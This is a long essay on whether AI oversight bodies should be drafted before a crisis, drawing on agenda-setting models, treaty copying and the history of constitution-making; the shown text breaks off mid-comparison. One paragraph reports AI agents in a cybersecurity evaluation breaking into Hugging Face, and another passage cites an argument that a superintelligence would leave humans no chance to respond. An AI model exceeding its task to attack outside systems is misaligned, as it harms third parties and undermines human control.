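# Should AI governance institutions be designed in advance for use after a crisis?

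## What does it mean to design an AI oversight body before a crisis?

An AI oversight body is a public agency, commission or international organisation with authority to inspect, license, restrict or investigate AI development. Some researchers and policy institutes expect governments to create strong oversight bodies only after a serious accident or attack involving AI. They conclude that somebody should design them beforehand, so that a usable text exists when politicians want one. A *prepared draft* is any design for an institution, from a short outline to a complete bill, that exists before the crisis that might bring it into use.

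The practical decision is whether drafting a design now is worth the effort. It takes lawyers, engineers and officials away from other work, and what they write has no prospect of adoption this year and may never be adopted. The reason to do it anyway is that rules written in a few hurried weeks after a disaster might last for decades. Many people on both sides want some form of public AI oversight, but they disagree about when legislation becomes politically possible and how much anyone can usefully write before knowing what went wrong.

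### Five degrees of readiness

The amount of work done before a crisis can vary widely. The least is to state a principle about what must never happen, without designing an institution. For example, in September 2025 more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts used the UN General Assembly to call for global "red lines" on AI, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House.

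An outline goes further by describing where an institution would sit, whom it would serve and what it would do. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* sketches a network of technical experts that state attorneys general, state regulators and courts could call on to evaluate AI products. Congress would fund the network and anchor it at the Federal Trade Commission. This is enough detail for a reader to judge the idea, but not yet enough for a legislator to vote on it.

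Full legal text spells out the definitions, powers and duties. The Great American AI Act circulated in the US House of Representatives in 2026 as a discussion draft, a bill its sponsors publish for comment before introducing it. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced systems. The draft's sponsors, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, have since introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act.

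The next kind of advance design is a text that governments have already agreed on and need only decide to bring into force. The closest precedent Wilkinson and colleagues offer is a US-led draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The full draft existed years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases in 2016. The match is imperfect because governments had not agreed to the draft during those years.

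The most advanced form of readiness is a body that already exists and has powers that take effect only when a *trigger*, a condition stated in advance, is met. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has standing arrangements for a crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending them to financial shocks caused by AI. Coordinating regulators is a much weaker power than ordering a system to be switched off.

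The forms of preparation that would help most in an emergency are also the hardest to get before one. A small team can write an outline in a few weeks without anyone's permission, but an agreed treaty or a body with dormant powers needs the consent of governments. People who expect nothing to happen before a crisis say that this consent is missing.

### Windows and shocks

The case for preparing draws on two ideas from political science. John Kingdon described *policy windows*, short periods in which a politically blocked change becomes possible. He argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop more or less separately, and that a window opens when they come together. Thomas Birkland studied *focusing events*, sudden and visible harms that draw public and official attention to a problem. A focusing event can open a policy window, but many disasters change nothing, and windows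 close as attention moves on, interests regroup or another crisis arrives.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said Congress is "not super good at passing laws, unless there's a massive crisis", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Helen Toner worries 'not super functional' Congress will flub AI policy* (2024). She also worried that laws passed in a crisis would be knee-jerk.

### The case for preparing

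Wilkinson and colleagues make the argument at the international level, starting from the current deadlock. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Middle powers worry more about access to the technology than about rules for it. Regulators also have little money. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major private labs spend in a week. Better summits will not fix these problems, but a crisis might if it made inaction worse for governments than coordination.

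The paper argues that crises often produce governance of some kind but do not reliably produce good governance, and that the quality depends heavily on what people prepared. It therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties, built in modules that diplomats could match to the emergency, with red lines agreed in advance. It also recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response as well as research, and creating domestic emergency powers that take effect on a trigger and remain subject to judicial limits. Companies would build in ways to shut systems down and share more of what they know about failures. The paper calls this approach "explicitly second-best", behind a common solution found ahead of time.

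Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from their three main cases (the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19) that crises speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. That is a good reason to have an institution ready before a crisis, but a weaker reason to draft a treaty and hold it until one happens. The refrigerant amendment was drafted and held, but slow political alignment led to its adoption, not a sudden disaster.

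Similar calls exist in domestic politics. *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared*, an opinion piece published in The Progressive in April 2026, asks for "prepared legislation on the shelf" and for legal authority, in place beforehand, to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins. Legislators can draft a bill now and hold it until they have the votes, but they would have to pass the shutdown authority before the crisis, when the lack of a majority is the reason for holding bills in reserve.

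In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, Gab Sherman thinks writing proposals is the smaller part of the problem. The essay opens a series meant to test the hypothesis that advocates worried about AI would have more influence in a crisis if they had prepared their policies and positioned themselves beforehand. Plenty of proposals already exist, but Sherman thinks advocates lack years of acquaintance with the congressional staff who do the drafting, a reputation with committee chairs and agency officials, and proposals that the right people have already read and that are short enough to anchor a negotiation. Industry has many of these advantages, as well as more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

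Sherman supports the hypothesis with three American laws that followed a crisis and drew on earlier proposals, but also notes that all three came out of relationships inside government, which weakens the evidence. The cases show that insiders with a plan can succeed. Sherman leaves open whether outsiders can gain the same advantage by preparing harder, and treats this as a central question for the series.

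Some people who work on AI policy offer a more practical version of this advice. They say each organisation should keep a detailed checklist of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and revise it twice a year. It should then work backwards from the checklist to decide what to do now. Their comparison is with February 2020, just before COVID-19 pushed other issues aside. They argue that officials in such a moment have no time to think and fall back on what they learned earlier.

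Advance planning had a small test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before the month ended, the House had a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Some people who had done this kind of planning said afterwards that it had been very helpful. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is second-hand and concerns how organisations coped with an incident, which reveals little about whether a prepared design would have become law. Planning ahead can also backfire if an organisation mistakes a minor incident for the crisis it planned for, because it then uses up credibility that others will need later.

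### Legislate now

Some people think it is a mistake to wait for a crisis. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wants Congress to set AI safety rules before something "horrifying" happens, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) criticizes the hope, common among people worried about AI, that smaller disasters will persuade everyone else. Elmore writes that "Regulation cannot be written in blood alone" and finds it awful to hope for what one is trying to prevent.

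A harder objection is that an institution drafted for use after a crisis may be useless in the worst case. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear AI disaster would almost have to come from a system much less capable than the one to fear most, because a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would leave nobody a chance to respond. *Warning shots*, an essay on the same question, adds that this makes AI unlike other industries, where politicians could mostly wait for the first bad accident before acting. The draft could still matter a good deal in lesser crises, so the force of the objection depends on how much of the danger one thinks lies in a single event that nobody would survive.

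The premise of deadlock may also be outdated, at least in the United States. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more broadly willing to regulate by September 2026, though perhaps not quickly. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece from an advocacy group with a declared stake in AI safety legislation, cites the FRONTIER Act as proof that the debate is no longer abstract.

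People trying to pass a bill now and people preparing one for after a crisis can often work from the same text, since a bill that fails this year can serve as a prepared draft the next. They differ over what it should contain, because a bill meant to pass now needs enough votes in the current legislature. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes the bill as combining audits, incident reporting and an emergency authority with limits on what states may regulate. Some safety advocates oppose any such limits, and someone drafting a bill for the week after a catastrophe might leave them out.

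### Build capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well later. Their reasons are that nobody can predict what the most powerful systems will do, and that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

Much of their case against early rules rests on two examples. The first is the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The second is SB 1047, a California bill that passed in the summer of 2024 but was vetoed. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than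 $6 million. The bill's threshold would have been outdated within a few months, and changing it would have required a new bill.

So they favour reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, and definitions that an agency can update. The burden can be very light. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Germany took a step of this kind on 8 June 2026, when its National Security Council decided to set up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI.

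The SB 1047 story is weaker evidence against preparing drafts in advance than it first seems. Winter and Bullock mention that earlier versions of the bill had a definition that regulators could update more easily, and that the fixed sum was probably added to reassure startups. So a better draft existed, and bargaining made it worse. Building capacity also requires drafting, since somebody has to write the law that lets an office demand information. An office that understands a dangerous system but has no authority over it must still go to the legislature in the middle of the emergency.

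The Asterisk essay also warns that capacity can vanish when the government changes. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in its first week. The essay proposes putting expertise into statute and spreading it beyond the executive branch. One of its models is the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice from 1972. Congress defunded that office in 1995, so statute offers only partial protection.

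### Distrust laws made in a crisis

The most difficult objection to prepared drafts comes from financial law. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes a recurring pattern in major American financial legislation. Congress acts only after a crisis, when it knows little about what happened. Legislators feel they must act fast, so they adopt "off-the-rack solutions" that the policy entrepreneurs they listen to have already been promoting. These solutions fit the problem badly, their flaws emerge as markets change, and American checks and balances make the law very hard to revise. Chatham House sees prepared drafts as a way to avoid improvisation, but in Romano's account, such ready-made proposals are how bad laws usually get passed.

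*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the view that crisis legislation is ill-considered, arguing that many kinds of event lead to financial laws and that those laws often contain new institutional designs. Romano's own remedy can be written into a law years before the law is needed. It consists of sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and compulsory review, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains.

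Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that good policy comes from experience, and that rushing to regulate new tools such as AI companions cuts the learning short. Early drafting only partly addresses this concern, because it gives drafters time to think but not experience of a crisis that has not happened.

### Why look at constitutions?

AI has so far produced few cases for testing these claims, but constitutions offer many more. Countries have written hundreds of them, often within months of a war, a revolution or the fall of a regime, sometimes from an existing draft and sometimes from almost nothing. Like a law that founds an oversight body, a constitution creates institutions, assigns them powers and determines who may check them. Historians have recorded who wrote many of these texts, how long they took and what material the writers started with, so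 researchers can examine whether haste did harm and whether earlier drafts survived.

The comparison with a constitution is limited because an AI oversight body has a much narrower mandate and works inside a state that already has courts and a legislature. A constitution distributes public authority as a whole, so its drafters have to bargain over elections, courts, rights and sometimes religion. An oversight body should therefore be easier to design in advance, but it is also easier to do without, since a government can carry on for years with no AI agency.

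Plans for AI oversight also go out of date faster than draft constitutions. SB 1047's cost threshold would have been out of date within months, while an old draft constitution may need only light revision because parliaments and courts do roughly the same jobs they did fifty years ago.

The politicians who write a constitution usually understand their country's conflicts at least as well as anyone else. With AI, as Wilkinson and colleagues stress, private companies hold most of the information about what the systems can do and how they fail. People who draft an oversight law from outside those companies therefore lack some of the information they need, and after an accident the legislators who take up the draft may have to ask the company responsible what happened.

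## Why might a text written beforehand shape decisions made after a crisis?

A prepared draft could end up in a law made after a crisis because nobody has time to write another. It could also shape the law because whoever controls the vote offers no alternative, or because bargaining starts from the first text proposed. Later drafters also face limits that other people set before they began, though they sometimes ignore those limits. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

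### Too little time to search

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) argued in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* that decisions often don't follow the textbook sequence, in which officials define a problem, list the possible responses, compare their consequences and pick one. They had universities mainly in mind, where people hold inconsistent goals, do not fully understand how the institution works, and take part in decisions only some of the time.

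In Cohen and colleagues' model, problems, solutions, people with some time to spend, and occasions for a decision arrive more or less independently. Each occasion is a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have to hand, and the result depends heavily on what is in the bin at the time. A solution is somebody's product and often exists before the problem does. They call a solution "an answer actively looking for a question". Kingdon's account of policy windows builds on this model.

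An institute that has spent two years designing a licensing system will probably propose licensing whether the crisis is a stolen model, a cyberattack or a financial crash. Legislators who must announce something within days have a good reason to accept its prepared draft, because they do not have time to look for alternatives.

Cohen and colleagues simulated the model on a computer, with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems. They ran it in 324 situations that differed in workload, who could take part in what, and the order in which things arrived. The simulated organisation made some choices by working through the problems attached to them, and others before any problem became attached ("oversight") or after the problems had moved to another choice ("flight"). On average it made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Oversight and flight accounted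 for 45% of choices under a light workload, 70% under a moderate one and 64% under a heavy one.

This resembles the familiar complaint that a legislature passed a law after a disaster and the problem is still there. It is weaker support for writing drafts in advance, because the simulation contains no individual solutions that compete with each other. It represents solutions only as a single number, fixed at 0.6, which sets how much of everybody's effort counts. So the simulation could not test whether an existing solution has a better chance than one that somebody still has to write.

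Trade agreements show more directly how much text negotiators reuse. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, took 211 English-language agreements between two parties, signed from 1954 to 2009, and compared each with the agreements that already existed, for a total of 22,351 comparisons. Their software counted any run of at least five identical words as a match. On average, an agreement shared 58% of its text with its closest match, and the median was 69%. Stricter and looser definitions of a match moved the average by at most ten percentage points. Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina were 99% the same. A 2008 agreement between Canada and Peru contains annexes listing what Colombia would open to foreign suppliers, apparently because Canada was negotiating with Colombia at around the same time and somebody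 pasted in the wrong text.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why negotiators copy. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) reproduces the abstract of the study's published version, which reports that copying is most common among governments with little capacity and among powerful states that want to spread their own rules. PoliSciData summarises another 2019 study, by Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, which examined 348 trade agreements and found that negotiators reuse standard language mainly for efficiency. An outsider with a competent text has some chance of seeing it copied if negotiators mainly want to save effort, but if power is the main reason, the text the strongest party brought will spread.

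Shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation either, because trade negotiators still copy even though their talks routinely last three to five years. In nearly all the most extreme cases that Allee and Elsig list, a country or bloc was reusing one of its own earlier treaties. A think tank's draft usually lacks the government backing that those treaties had. The finding is good evidence that officials like text they already know, and it suggests that a draft AI law would do better if it borrowed its clauses from statutes that the legislature's own lawyers have used before.

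### The only draft on the table

Having a text ready gives its drafters more influence if nobody else can put a different one to the vote. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much more in the case of local spending. A school board or highway department proposes a budget, which voters can only accept or reject. Whatever remains in force if they reject it is called the *fallback*. Open competition between proposals would normally lead to the budget preferred by the median voter, the one in the middle when everyone is lined up by preferred spending. An official who alone controls the proposal can get a larger budget, because voters can only choose between the proposal and the fallback.

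The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose oversight is scored from 0, meaning none, to 10, meaning every frontier model (the most advanced AI systems of the day) needs a licence. The legislator with the deciding vote wants 5 and dislikes a law more the further it is from 5 in either direction. If everybody thinks present law delivers 3, the legislator will accept any proposal from 3 to 7, because each is at least as close to 5 as present law is. In general, if the legislator wants *m* and the fallback is some lower level *q*, proposals from *q* to 2*m* − *q* pass.

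Then a crisis shows that present law delivers 0. Nobody has repealed anything, but people have discovered that the law does not work. The fallback is now 5 points from what the legislator wants, so anything from 0 to 10 passes, counting a tie as a yes, as Romer and Rosenthal do. If one author holds the only draft and legislators cannot amend it, the outcome depends on what that author wants:

| Level the author wants | Result before the crisis | Result after the crisis |
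|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 (no new law) | 1 |

If legislators can amend freely, the result is 5 in every case, because someone will always propose a change that moves the text closer to what the deciding legislator wants.

By making rejection worse, a crisis makes the only draft more valuable, whether the draft is good or bad. The legislator wants 5 both before and after the crisis. The author who wants 10 could move the law 2 points away from that preference before the crisis and can move it 5 points away afterwards. The author who wants 3 did not need a draft before the crisis, because present law already seemed to deliver 3, but needs one afterwards to keep the law from ending up at 5.

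Rival drafts take much of this power away. If drafts at 10 and 3 both reach the vote, the legislator picks 3, which is closer to 5. The stricter draft would have to move below 7 to win, the other would then have to move up, and both would end up near 5. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether real competition would go that far, since organising an alternative can be expensive.

This result depends on the example's assumptions. If the legislator objects twice as strongly to too much regulation as to too little, the strictest proposal that passes after the crisis is 7.5. A real crisis would probably also change what the legislator wants. If the preferred level rises from 5 to 8, free amendment already produces 8, and the strict author gains only 2 points by controlling the text. So a sole draft is most powerful when a disaster discredits the existing law without changing what legislators want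 in its place.

School budget votes in Oregon tested the fallback's effect. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected the proposed budget often fell back to very low spending or none at all. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The result is useful because the rule changed while the basic procedure stayed the same. However, voters deciding on a school budget are in a simpler position than a legislature after a disaster. If the result carries over, a legislature that first passed a modest temporary measure, such as a short extension of an existing regulator's powers, could then reject a bad permanent law without leaving the country unprotected.

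The same logic is a problem for the sunset clauses that Romano favours, because a law that isn't renewed leaves no law at all. Romer and Rosenthal discussed sunset proposals made in Congress in the 1970s and suspected that they might strengthen the agencies they were meant to discipline, because legislators would approve generous budgets to avoid a shutdown. If an AI agency's founding law expires after five years, the agency might get a careful review or it might get to write its own renewal under a deadline, depending largely on whether anyone else can draft one.

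Some later theory reduces the importance of the crisis. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one person can make repeated proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. That person gets their preferred result whatever the law was at the start, even though the voters understand what is happening. The proof requires policies that can vary in many ways, so that the proposer can always assemble a new majority. It would fail if policy were a single number from 0 to 10, because once the law reached the median voter's preference, say 5, no majority would vote to change it. But real AI bills do vary in many ways, and if the model describes a legislature well, the people who control its agenda do not need a crisis to get what they want.

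These models are probably discouraging for outside advocates, because they all give the power to whoever decides what comes to a vote. In a legislature, that is usually a committee chair or a party leader. An institute with a finished bill cannot stop amendments, but it can offer its text to someone who can. This is close to Sherman's point that relationships with those people matter more than another proposal. The institute may also be the only group with a text ready in the first few days, but it loses that advantage once someone else finishes one.

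### Starting the bargaining

Even when everyone is free to propose changes, the result may end up closer to the first text because of what psychologists call *anchoring*. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to estimate closer to it than they otherwise would. The first offer in a negotiation can have this effect.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, combined 374 measured effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who made the first offer got better terms than people who went second, by 0.42 standard deviations on average. First movers therefore come out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations, according to *The start of the deal*, a plain-language account from the Swiss business school IMD. The size of the offer mattered more than who went first, with ambitious first offers beating moderate ones by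 1.14 standard deviations.

These gains cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. Ambitious offers also led to more breakdowns and left the other side less satisfied. Both effects were about 0.4 standard deviations, though the estimate for breakdowns comes from only seven studies. In two further experiments with 2,121 participants, Petrowsky and colleagues traced the breakdowns and dissatisfaction to anger. The effect on counteroffers seemed instead to occur because a high opening price brings to mind reasons why a high price might be fair. If that carries over to legislation, a draft with a strict licensing rule would get people thinking about the dangers that licensing prevents, provided the draft did not anger them.

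The effect is probably smaller for a law than for a price. The negotiations in the studies covered 1.6 issues on average and never more than eight, while a bill to create an oversight body might have dozens. Petrowsky and colleagues found that the effects of first offers, good and bad, shrank as negotiations became more complex. Results also varied so much between settings that going first would sometimes be a disadvantage. Anchoring is most plausible for the numbers in a bill, such as the size of a fine, the deadline for reporting an accident or the amount of computing power above which a model needs a licence. Legislators often have no firm view on these, and a figure from a prepared draft may be the first one they see. There is much less reason to think anchoring would affect whether they create an agency at all.

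An early first offer can also be too low. A seller who names a price first and underestimates what the buyer would pay loses money. People who draft an AI law in quiet times face the same risk, because they naturally write something that might pass then. On the scale above, the author who wants 10 might settle on a draft at 7 because nothing stricter could pass before the crisis. If legislators then adopt that draft in a week when 10 would have passed, the preparation has made the law 3 points weaker. Preparing a stronger version as well is a sensible precaution, though it adds work and may be embarrassing if the draft leaks.

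### Limits from before and after

Earlier decisions can restrict what later drafters write. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) divides the restrictions on a constitution-writing assembly into two kinds. *Upstream constraints* are instructions imposed before the assembly starts work, usually by the authority that convened it or chose its members. *Downstream constraints* come from whoever must approve the finished text. If the drafters know that a king can veto the document or voters can reject it, they have to write something the king or the voters will accept.

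Assemblies often ignored their instructions. The Continental Congress told the Philadelphia convention of 1787 to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, the existing agreement between the American states. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. They also changed the approval procedure to require the consent of special conventions in nine states rather than of every state legislature. Many members of the French assembly of 1789 arrived with orders from their constituents to give the king an absolute veto and to vote separately by estate (clergy, nobility and commoners), but the assembly disregarded both orders.

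West Germany's drafters in 1948–49 had less freedom, since foreign armies occupied the country. The Western Allies wanted most powers to go to the regional states and voters to approve the constitution in a referendum. The Germans used the Communist takeover in Prague in February 1948 to argue that a referendum would give Communist propaganda an opening and that an excessively decentralised Germany would be easy prey. They got approval by the state legislatures instead of a referendum, and more central power than the Allies had asked for, though they still had to follow some Allied instructions.

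Elster thinks the outcomes in Philadelphia and Paris were to be expected. People call an assembly because the old regime has failed, so its members see little reason to obey that regime. This weakens the hope that a prepared draft will bind legislators after a crisis. If assemblies ignored formal instructions from the bodies that created them, legislators can certainly ignore a think tank's report. Upstream limits should be stronger for an ordinary AI law than for a constitution, because the courts and the existing constitution remain in place and a legislature cannot dispense with them. But these limits come from institutions with their own power, which a draft lacks unless someone adopts it.

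Downstream constraints are probably more useful to people preparing a draft, who can at least study who will have to approve it. SB 1047, for example, passed the California legislature, but the governor vetoed it. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) expect people involved early in drafting to have disproportionate influence, through agenda control and inertia. They add that early drafters may anticipate what later participants want and write that. A draft can therefore pass almost unchanged because its drafters had already made concessions, which makes it hard to tell from the final law how much influence they had.

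### Four tests of influence

A prepared draft can resemble a later decision without having influenced it. Four checks, here called the *influence tests*, help to show whether a draft changed a decision.

The most obvious way to check for *uptake*, the adoption of a draft's wording or substance in the final instrument, is to look for shared text or design. Long identical passages are good evidence, but two laws can also share language because both copied a third or used standard legal phrases. Odd features are more informative. For example, the Colombian annexes in the Canada–Peru agreement could hardly have been drafted independently. Where legislators have rewritten everything in their own words, researchers have to look for an unusual structure or combination of powers.

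A draft can only have shaped a law passed after a crisis if it existed before the crisis and the people who wrote the law had it in time to use it. Organisations update their proposals after a disaster and later remember having said it all along, so only a version dated before the crisis counts as evidence. It also helps to know who had read the draft, because a report can be on a website for years without reaching anyone who drafts laws.

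A historian also has to ask which rival options were available. If legislators picked one of five similar proposals, any of the other four would have produced much the same law. Allee and Elsig found that, in the trade agreements that copied most heavily, the second-closest earlier treaty usually overlapped with the new one nearly as much as the closest did, often by 80% or more. Without the closest treaty, the new agreement might have looked about the same. A high percentage of copied text therefore shows that negotiators reused earlier language, but not that any particular source was necessary.

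The last check is whether the drafted provisions survived the bargaining. A law could keep nine-tenths of a draft's wording but drop the power to halt the training of a dangerous model, which may have been the reason for writing the draft. SB 1047 lost an easily updated definition of the models it covered during bargaining. It is therefore more useful to compare the draft and the law clause by clause, with most attention to the clauses that somebody had a reason to oppose.

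If a law shares wording with a text written before it, that shows legislators borrowed from the text. The evidence that the borrowing changed the outcome comes mainly from the options that competed with the text and the parts of it that survived.

### The drafts nobody used

Lists of successful drafts are poor evidence that drafting works, because they omit the drafts that failed. Suppose ten laws passed after a crisis drew on earlier drafts. The success rate is 83% if people had written twelve such drafts, but 2% if they had written five hundred. Sherman's three American laws have this problem, in addition to the one Sherman points out, that insiders wrote them.

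Unused drafts are probably numerous, but they are hard to count. A bill that dies in committee leaves a public record, but a memo that nobody took up may survive only on an old hard drive. Ginsburg and colleagues estimate that in any given year countries replace four or five constitutions, amend ten to fifteen, and consider about twenty more proposals for revision. Some of those proposals will succeed later, so the figures don't give a failure rate, but they show how much drafting goes on besides the texts that historians write about.

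Even a complete count of drafts would leave out the crises for which nobody had prepared anything. If a strong new institution followed a quarter of the crises with a draft available and a quarter of those without one, the drafts made no difference to whether an institution appeared, though they might still have made it better or worse. Preparing can also be worthwhile even if drafts rarely succeed. An outline that takes a few weeks could be worth writing at odds of fifty to one against success if the resulting agency would last for decades, while several years of work on a complete treaty would need better odds or a much larger benefit.

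When many drafts exist, one may resemble the eventual law by chance. If fifty organisations publish different designs for an AI agency, one of them will be closest to whatever the legislature eventually creates, even if no legislator has read any of them. That organisation will believe it was influential, and it may have striking parallels to cite as evidence.

A harder problem is that legislators may adopt a draft because it already matched what powerful people wanted. Suppose the deciding legislator wanted a 5 on the scale from 0 to 10. If a draft at 5 becomes a law at 5, that is almost no evidence that the draft influenced the decision, but a draft at 9 that becomes a law at 9 is much better evidence. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where the people in charge adopted a draft that differed from what they had wanted. Finding these cases requires an independent record of what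 they wanted, such as earlier votes, private letters or a rival bill of their own.

Even when a draft matches what powerful people want, it may get a law passed in three weeks instead of eight months, before attention moves on. It may also settle details they never thought about, such as who appoints the inspectors or whether the agency can demand documents without going to court. Drafters probably have most of their influence on details like these, and historians are more likely to find that influence by comparing the draft with the law clause by clause than by reading the speeches politicians gave when the law passed.

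## Do constitutions written quickly turn out worse?

Constitutions written quickly seem to turn out somewhat worse on the few measures researchers have used, but the evidence that haste is the cause is much weaker. A ruler with no serious opponents can finish a constitution in weeks, and the lack of opposition, rather than the speed, may make it worse. The statistics are also of little use for judging drafts prepared in advance, because researchers usually measure drafting time from when a government announces a new constitution or a drafting body first meets.

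### How long drafting takes

Ginsburg and colleagues took a random sample of 150 of the 806 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005, and found start and end dates for 148. The process took 16 months on average, with a standard deviation of 22 months. A few very long processes pull that average up. The median was only ten months, so finishing within a year is fairly ordinary. Myanmar spent 17 years on its 2008 constitution, while American officials wrote the basic text of Japan's 1946 constitution in little over a week.

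Ginsburg and colleagues remark that very short and very long constitution-making processes both seem to occur in non-democracies, but they call this anecdotal and did not test it. They suggest that a very short process leaves the public no time to organise, and that a very long one outlasts public attention.

One of their examples is Romania in 1938. A new cabinet took power on 12 February and said it would appoint a commission to draft a constitution. The text came out on 21 February. Three days later, voters had to declare their choice aloud under a state of siege, and on 27 February the king put the constitution into force. It set up a royal dictatorship. More careful drafting would hardly have helped, because the king got the constitution he wanted.

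### Who took part in the drafting

*When Talk Trumps Text* (Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi 2015), the best-known study of how the process of writing a constitution affects the result, examined 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. It did not measure how quickly they were written. It counted 62 countries that were more democratic three years later and 70 that were not, but the split depends heavily on the index. On Polity, which rates countries from −10 to +10, democracy rose in 73 cases and fell or stayed the same in 45. On the Unified Democracy Score, which combines several indices, it rose in 51 and fell or stayed the same in 72. The remaining cases had no data.

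To explain the difference, they divided each process into drafting, debate and ratification, and rated public participation at each stage. The lowest rating, "decreed", meant a strong executive, a committee it had appointed or a ruling party kept control. The highest meant the public had a real say, which at the drafting stage required freely elected drafters, systematic input from civil society or strong transparency. The middle rating covered mixtures of the two. The three ratings were added to give a score from 0 to 6, and the average was 2.5.

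Each extra point was associated with a Polity score about 1.2 points higher over the first three years, after controlling for earlier democracy, wealth, foreign aid and several other factors. When the researchers tested the stages separately, drafting mattered most. Moving from decreed to open drafting was associated with a gain of 2.24 Polity points. The debate stage had no statistically significant effect, and ratification had a significant effect in only one of six tests. A referendum on the finished text therefore seems a poor substitute for involving people in the drafting.

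This result rests on few cases. Only 17 of the constitutions had open drafting, and the regressions used at most 78 constitutions because of missing data. Countries that chose an open process may also have been about to become more democratic anyway. Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to rule this out by using general strikes as an *instrument*, something that should affect democracy only by making drafting more open. But a general strike can also bring down a dictator, which would make a country more democratic however it wrote its constitution.

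Other research on public participation is mixed. Eisenstadt and colleagues themselves report that Jennifer Widner, a political scientist at Princeton, found no link between public consultation and better protection of political rights. Martin (2025), in *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*, uses newer data on 300 processes from 1974 to 2021, 40.3% of which included public consultation. Martin argues that politicians consult the public when it suits them, with newcomers in democracies doing it to justify breaking with the old order and ruling coalitions in autocracies doing it to protect arrangements that favour them. Eritrea's provisional government spent three years on its constitution and drew more than 400,000 people into debates on the draft, but the country became one of the world's most repressive dictatorships.

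Researchers agree more that rival groups need to take part. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) covers constitutions adopted under democracy between 1900 and 2015, and finds that agreements including the main political forces help liberal democracy, mostly in the constitution's early years. *Being There Is Half the Battle*, a later study that shares two authors with *When Talk Trumps Text*, also puts more weight on including organised groups that can speak for individuals.

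Preparing an AI law in advance means writing most of it before the crisis, when few people besides specialists are paying attention. If the finding about drafting also applies to AI laws, a public comment period after the crisis would come too late to make up for this lack of outside involvement. The drafters would have to involve companies, critics and the officials who would run the oversight body while the law was still being written.

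### Egypt and Tunisia

Egypt and Tunisia seem suited to a comparison of speed because they began from similar positions. Both overthrew a long-serving president in early 2011, and an Islamist party then became the largest in each country's elected body, with 42% of the seats in Egypt and 41% in Tunisia. *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty* (Aydin-Cakir, 2023) compares the constitutions that followed.

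Egypt took eight months to draft its 2012 constitution, from March to November. A court dissolved the first drafting assembly in April because members of parliament had chosen themselves for half the seats. A second assembly began work in June. In November President Morsi gave himself sweeping powers until the constitution was in place, and 29 of the assembly's 100 members resigned. The others approved the text on 30 November.

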